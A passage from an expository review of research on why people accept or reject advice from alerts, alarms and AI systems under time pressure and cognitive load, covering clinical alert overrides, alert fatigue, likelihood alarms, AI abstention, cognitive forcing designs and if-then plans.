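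In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied 24,849 such alerts in primary care, after the hospitals had removed many of the unimportant ones. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40 per cent. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides appropriate and the other 158 inappropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so it probably makes prescribers in general look worse than they were.

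Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at risk. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Accepting the alerts might not have prevented all of the additional events, since reviewers probably called an override inappropriate partly because the patient was at greater risk.

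Prescribers do accept some kinds of alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4 per cent otherwise, so they apparently sorted the alerts by a quick rule. Emergency staff, who often work under pressure, accepted 72 of 75. Pressure therefore doesn't always lead people to reject alerts, though these staff may have seen fewer patients with a history of taking these drugs.

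### Alert fatigue

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but they use the term for at least two processes. People may get more alerts than they can sort, or they may gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

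Clinicians who got one more reminder per visit were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. The drop is relative, so an acceptance rate of 20 per cent would fall to 14. At those rates, a clinician would accept an average of 0.6 reminders per visit when given three and 0.56 when given four, so the extra reminder would not increase the number accepted. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for each additional 5 percentage points in the share of a clinician's reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

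The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference. This doesn't show that being busy is harmless, because a full-time doctor sees more patients in a year than a part-time one without being more rushed in any given hour. The records had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time to test whether people get used to alerts. Only the reminder for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, and patients may have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study found that responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

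Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload account. They accepted under 1 per cent of the drug alerts, so they may have given these hardly any thought. Someone who has already decided to ignore every alert doesn't have to sort them. A hospital worker in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described something similar, saying the alerts were ineffective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

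### Crying wolf

Experiments with alarms give researchers more control over what people see. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the "cry-wolf effect", the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied this effect in a simulated chemical plant where people did another task at the same time. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were correct, depending on the group.

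*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes four experiments in which people responded to alarms that were sometimes wrong while doing another task. When people couldn't check the alarms, most either followed at least 90 per cent of them or ignored at least 90 per cent. They ignored nearly all of them only in groups where no more than half of the alarms were correct. When people could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. But when the researchers made the other task more demanding, people ignored alarms again. This is some of the most direct evidence that load can make people reject advice they would otherwise have checked.

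False alarms don't always do this much damage. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer with a joystick while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert that made as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 had one that made four false alarms for every miss. The second group responded about a second later under some conditions, but they steered better and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. The researchers suggest that the delay gave conflicts time to become clearer. About 70 per cent of the second group's alerts were correct, and they warn that the result may not hold when most alerts are false.

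False alarms can lead hospital staff to respond late or to stop responding. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of patient monitoring, describes staff who ignored alarms and sometimes disabled them.

One possible remedy is a likelihood alarm, which shows how confident the system is in each warning. In principle, busy people could then respond to strong warnings and ignore weak ones. Wickens and Colcombe tested this by adding a "maybe" level and found no general benefit. A third kind of signal takes effort to interpret, and one group responded faster with the extra level when steering was easy but more slowly when it was difficult.

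A 1988 experiment that Schuler describes found the opposite pattern. Likelihood alarms helped only when the steering task was hard, though just six students took part. In some later experiments, people with likelihood alarms also answered more of the true alarms and fewer of the false ones, especially when they were busy. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage over ordinary alarms when checking was more costly.

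Telling people in advance how reliable a system is comes closer to giving them knowledge of its errors. In a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues, an aid for identifying soldiers was always right when it answered "friend", but its "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. According to Schuler, people who knew how often its answers were correct relied on it more appropriately. In Schuler's own experiments, people who were given such information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who weren't. Bagheri and Jamieson reported that people in their 2004 flight-simulator experiment caught more of the automation's failures when they knew about its reliability, but Schuler reports no improvement in that experiment. None of these comparisons shows whether the information still helps when load increases.

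### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

If too much advice wears people out, they might be more willing to listen to an AI that gives less of it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and others that were clearly worse. People chose an option, read the AI's message and then confirmed or changed their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

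One group got advice from the AI on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions between the third and the sixth. The researchers told this second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both groups got sound advice on the last two decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

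| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Switched: saw themselves as experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Switched: everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden, 1 to 5: experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, 1 to 5: everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The "experts" were the 30 per cent who rated their own financial skills highest. Abstention had a more positive effect on them than on the others (p = 0.016), though the small drop among the others could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention, so the difference seems to come from how skilled they thought they were.

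Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own judgement. Someone who is confident in her answer has to decide whether to give it up each time the AI disagrees, and she avoids that decision when the AI abstains. Someone who finds the problem hard loses help when the AI abstains, and also has to work out why it did.

The experts' behaviour over time fits this account. When their first answer was wrong, experts in both groups initially accepted advice at similar rates (57 and 61 per cent). Later, the rate was 41 per cent among those whose AI always advised and 67 per cent among those whose AI had abstained. Abstention therefore seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance. The decline appeared in less than 15 minutes, even though the AI had given no bad advice, but it was only marginally significant.

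The burden explains only a small part of the difference, though. The researchers estimate that reducing it raised experts' acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of 15. People also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so those who had argued with the AI more may have remembered the task as harder.

The two groups also differed in how often the AI's advice contradicted their choices. On the two decisions where the abstention group got no advice, the AI recommended the other good option to the group that always got advice, even if they had already chosen well. They therefore saw about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one for the abstention group. Experts who saw more disagreements did not accept less advice later, but that group had only 55 experts, too few to rule out an effect. Needless advice may have put them off more than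 the amount of advice did, much as a repeated reminder might.

The experiment didn't vary time pressure or add a second task, and the AI had no weak spots for people to learn. The results show that confident people can start rejecting sound advice even without a deadline. How fast this happens when they are busy is unknown.

### What tips people towards acceptance or rejection

Four differences between these situations could explain why people under pressure sometimes accept everything and sometimes reject everything:

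| | Favours acceptance | Favours rejection | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Advice comes first | Own answer comes first | Yes, with and without timers |
| False alarms | Few | Many | Yes, including with a harder second task |
| Quicker action | Accepting | Dismissing | Not on its own |
| Blame | For ignoring a correct warning | For acting on a wrong one | Not under pressure |

The evidence on order comes mainly from the alien puzzles, where hurried people followed less of the bad advice if they had answered before seeing it. Cao and colleagues found that people followed advice less when they had little time to consider it, which is consistent with that result.

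Which response is quicker plausibly affects what people do, but this is harder to establish. A doctor can dismiss an alert with a click but has to change the prescription to accept it. With a chatbot's draft, accepting is quicker, because rejecting it means writing a new one. In the abstention experiment, people's first choice was already filled in when they saw the advice, so keeping it took less effort than switching. To test this factor alone, researchers would have to vary only which response takes longer, while keeping the advice, its accuracy and its timing the same.

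In practice, these factors often occur together. A doctor who gets an alert has usually chosen a medicine already, has seen many useless alerts and can dismiss this one at once. A student who asks a chatbot a question may have no answer of her own, has mostly received good answers before and can copy this one in seconds. A deadline could push the doctor to reject the alert and the student to accept the answer, even if it affected their thinking in the same way.

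Fear of blame could make people more likely to follow advice or more likely to dismiss it. A nurse who silences an alarm just before a patient collapses will face harder questions than one who responds to ten false alarms. But a doctor may hesitate to change a colleague's prescription on a computer's recommendation. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that prescribers overrode 59.6 per cent of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and that some left comments passing responsibility to another doctor. In the recruiting experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, telling participants that they were legally responsible for their decision didn't reliably make them check more, but they had plenty of time.

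## Making error knowledge usable under pressure

A busy doctor who dismisses every alert and a hurried student who copies every answer may both know that software makes mistakes, so reminding them is unlikely to help. They might do better with more time, an easier way to check the output, or less to remember. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, but seldom on overloaded people and almost never on people who had learned where an AI tends to fail.

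### More time where the AI is unsure

If people don't have time to check everything, they can at least spend it where errors are most likely. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, worked out when this is the best policy. They split cases into those where the AI is confident and those where it is unsure. They assume that extra time makes people more accurate on the unsure cases but not on the confident ones, where it may even lead them to overrule good advice. The best policy is then to give each confident case the shortest acceptable time and divide the rest among the unsure ones:

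time per unsure case = (average time per case − share of confident cases × shortest time) ÷ share of unsure cases

A user who knows where the AI tends to make mistakes can use that knowledge, instead of the AI's confidence, to decide what to check. Suppose the paralegal has an hour for 30 contracts, six of which have handwritten changes. If she divides the time equally, she has two minutes per contract, which is only enough for a glance. If she instead spends one minute on each of the 24 ordinary contracts, she has 36 minutes left for the other six, or six minutes each, which is enough for a full check. At a 30 per cent error rate, the AI gets an average of 1.8 of those six summaries wrong. Full checks would find about 1.6 of the errors, while glances that catch one error in ten would find about 0.2.

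To test whether extra time helps, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students and were told the right answers, then judged 36 more with an AI's prediction shown. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so people who had learned the task had a fair chance of spotting the error. Participants rejected 48 per cent of these planted errors with 10 seconds and 67 per cent with 25.

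Extra time made no visible difference on the other 28 cases. People disagreed with the AI on only about a tenth of them at every time limit, although its overall accuracy implies that it was wrong on a quarter. More time apparently didn't help because people didn't know enough to notice those mistakes.

In a second experiment, 479 people judged 40 students. The AI lacked three of the ten facts that participants could see. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high".

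| Group | Seconds per case | Right on all cases | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, long and short times at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence label | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to the cases where the AI was unsure barely helped until people were also told why they had the extra time. The label gave them, when they needed it, the kind of information that a user who knows the AI's weak spots already has. But no group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may explain the improvement. Even with both, people avoided far fewer of these errors than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI.

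The policy didn't improve overall accuracy either. One reason may be that an AI's confidence is an imperfect guide to where it goes wrong. Judging from the reported accuracy figures, 6 of the AI's 16 errors were on cases where it was confident, and the policy gave people only 10 seconds for these. The group without the label also followed the AI less often on those cases. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these people came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its worst predictions.

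Everyone in these experiments worked within a time limit, so the results do apply to people in a hurry. Nobody had a second task.

### Limits on speed and caseload

Organisations can also stop people from deciding too fast. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. Making people pause reduced overreliance when their trust was high, but didn't reduce underreliance when it was low. The method depends on asking people about their trust repeatedly, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour. The participants also had no deadline.

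A minimum review time only helps if the caseload shrinks to match. Thirty contracts at three minutes each take ninety minutes, so a paralegal who has an hour to review them would have to work late or get around the rule.

Some evidence on caseload comes from cervical cancer screening. US rules allow one person to examine no more than 100 slides by microscope in 24 hours. In 2010 Elsheikh and colleagues reported that screeners who used an automated imaging system became significantly less accurate when they examined more than 100 slides a day. The system made each slide quicker to examine, so larger caseloads looked reasonable.

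Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they'll think more, though. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago, people who had AI from the start of a writing task went back to the source documents less once they began writing. Even when they had enough time, they seemed not to think further about the argument.

When the caseload can't shrink, reviewers can vary how deeply they check. Conklin and colleagues propose a submarine system that would decide whether to log an AI finding without review, show the operator only its riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass it to a team on shore. They recognise that holding findings back from busy operators could teach them to approve whatever they see, so the system would also make operators review a sample of routine findings and would keep the rest for later audit.

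Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act set rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer could still teach a reviewer all of an AI's weak spots and then give her only ten seconds per case, although a regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective.

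Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule requires checks even when a reviewer wouldn't think to make one, but it doesn't guarantee reviewers time to do them.

### Putting the evidence beside the claim

A tool that makes checking easier helps hurried people without giving them more time. If it cut the paralegal's check from six minutes to two and she still caught nine errors in ten, her threshold under the deadline would fall from 33 to 11 per cent, and she would go back to checking the contracts with handwritten changes. If Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, had seen the matching blog passage beside each quotation, he could have spotted the false ones at a glance.

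Showing sources seems to work better than showing explanations. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People overrelied less when the chatbot cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. The 400-person trial from the same review tested a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words in a chatbot's answers. In some conditions, people became more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on the AI. A design can therefore reduce overreliance while making people more confident in the mistakes they still make.

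A chatbot's answers are harder to check when it draws on a database, because it may misstate the facts it retrieved, it may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the database may be wrong. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking answers based on FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases taken from more than 155,000 scientific papers. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, an early version failed to recognise spinach as something to look up, and the only sign was a missing row in a table beside the answer.

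Five people who tried that early version tended to trust the tables too much and to stay close to the chatbot's answer. The finished tool shows the evidence first and the answer afterwards. Users can trace a claim to the sentence in the original paper, correct what the chatbot retrieved, and ask for a new answer. Six people with food-science experience used these features to find mismatches and gaps, but they could not check a fact that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

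The study had six users and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool shortens checks or catches more errors. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which even experts on such databases trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams. The best measurements of how easier checks affect reliance still come from the maze experiments, where people had no deadline.

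### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. With one forcing design, people answered before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. With another they had to click to see the advice, and with the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The three designs did about equally well. The table compares them with designs that showed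 the advice and an explanation immediately:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex", 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult", 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

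Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient for about 67 per cent of those meals with forcing, compared with 72 per cent without it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the AI's errors do.

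Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that users of consumer tools "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when the systems are useful. Professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept those demands.

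The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more named both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. For the others, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort less.

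Later studies suggest that which question people are asked matters more than how much thinking it demands. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third had to do both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

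The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and it didn't increase the load people reported. Combining it with the question about a failed step brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Users thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the less effective question.

Leaving gaps in an explanation is a milder way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and another with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

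### When people have no effort to spare

Cognitive forcing works best on people who could check but wouldn't otherwise bother. It takes some of their time and doesn't give them more working memory. Suppose the paralegal's software asks her a question about every summary, and each answer takes a minute and reveals no errors. In her hour with 30 contracts, the questions take 30 minutes and the ordinary contracts take 24. That leaves six minutes, enough for one full check instead of the six she could do without the questions. If the software asks only about contracts with handwritten changes, she has time for five. Knowing the weak spot makes forcing practical, because only a few cases need the extra step.

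Advice to make work more demanding has the same problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) supports setting demanding tasks by citing Toker and Akgun's finding that more complex tasks can reduce reliance on generative AI. But people in the maze experiments accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes got harder. A harder task may encourage people to think for themselves if they have time, but make them rely more on the AI if they don't.

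The little direct evidence on forcing under pressure is more encouraging than this reasoning suggests. In the alien experiment, hurried people overrelied less if they had to answer before seeing the advice, though they also took longer. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues set a deadline for each decision or added a second task.

A gentler approach is to tell people which decisions deserve attention. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players. At critical moments, an AI showed players the best move in some games and only told them that the moment was critical in others. Seeing the best move helped more with that move, but players then did worse on the moves that followed. The alert improved both the immediate move and the later ones. Expert players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of a recommended move from the alert alone, while less experienced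 players got less.

Poulidis and colleagues argue that such alerts take time and effort to use, so a reliable recommendation may be better for overloaded people. But their AI was extremely accurate. Where an AI is prone to errors, an overloaded user has the most reason to doubt its recommendation, and it may be safer for her to postpone the case or pass it to a colleague.

### Plans that do the remembering

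An alert on a case where the AI is likely to be wrong also saves the user from having to remember where it makes mistakes. General warnings are bad at this because they look the same on every case. In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's error disclaimer easier to notice. People took longer to respond and monitored their own work more, which suggests that the warning came to mind. But slower answers aren't necessarily better, and hurried users have the least time to slow down.

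Users can also prepare their own reminders by making if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. An example is "If the contract has handwriting, then I will open the original", which connects a specific sign with a specific action, unlike a general goal such as "I will check the AI's work carefully". According to the theory, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed in the 1990s, seeing the sign then prompts the action with little further thought. A plan could therefore help with the steps that cognitive load is most likely to disrupt: remembering the AI's weak spot, recognising it and deciding to check.

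Brandstatter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), in *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*, tested whether such plans still work when people are distracted. In the first of four studies, 41 patients at a German hospital for opiate withdrawal agreed to write a CV by five o'clock that day. About half planned where, when and how they would start it, and the rest made the same kind of plan for lunch. Among patients still in withdrawal, whose symptoms and cravings were presumably very distracting, 8 of the 10 who had planned the CV finished it, compared with none of the 11 who had planned lunch. Among patients past withdrawal, 4 of the 10 who had planned the CV finished it, compared with none of the 10 who had planned lunch.

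These differences are large, but the two groups of patients differed in more than cognitive load. Those past withdrawal had daytime therapy sessions and less free time, which may be why fewer of them finished. The study shows that plans can help distracted people, but it can't show that plans work equally well with and without distraction.

Two laboratory studies varied load directly. In one, 68 students worked on nonsense syllables while pressing a button whenever a number appeared, but not when a letter did. Students who had planned to respond especially fast to the number 5 were 34 milliseconds faster on it than on other numbers, compared with 5 milliseconds for students who had only practised writing it. The plan helped about as much when the syllable task was hard as when it was easy.

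In the other study, 33 students followed a moving circle with a computer mouse while responding to numbers inside it. They responded 83 milliseconds faster to the chosen number with a plan and 62 milliseconds faster without one. Making the circle harder to follow increased the load, cutting their tracking score from 97 to 82 per cent, but didn't reliably reduce the benefit of the plan (90 milliseconds on easy tracking and 80 on hard).

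Pressing a button is far simpler than checking a contract. With a plan, the paralegal might reliably open the original but still be too distracted to compare the clauses. Most laboratory studies find that plans help young adults remember to do things, but some find no benefit. No published study seems to have tested if-then plans with AI advice, with or without pressure. The experiment would be simple, because researchers could teach all participants the same weak spot and have only half of them turn it into a plan.

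*More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018) found that people also tend to carry out a plan in situations that resemble the one they planned for, which hurts their performance when those situations need a different response. A plan to check the AI's answer would therefore be safer than a plan to reject it, because using it in the wrong situation would waste a few minutes rather than lead someone to discard good advice.

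Plans may be easier to change than well-practised habits. The students tracking the circle seemed able to drop their plan when the researchers told them to use a different method. That would be useful when an update changes where an AI tends to make errors, if someone tells users about the change.
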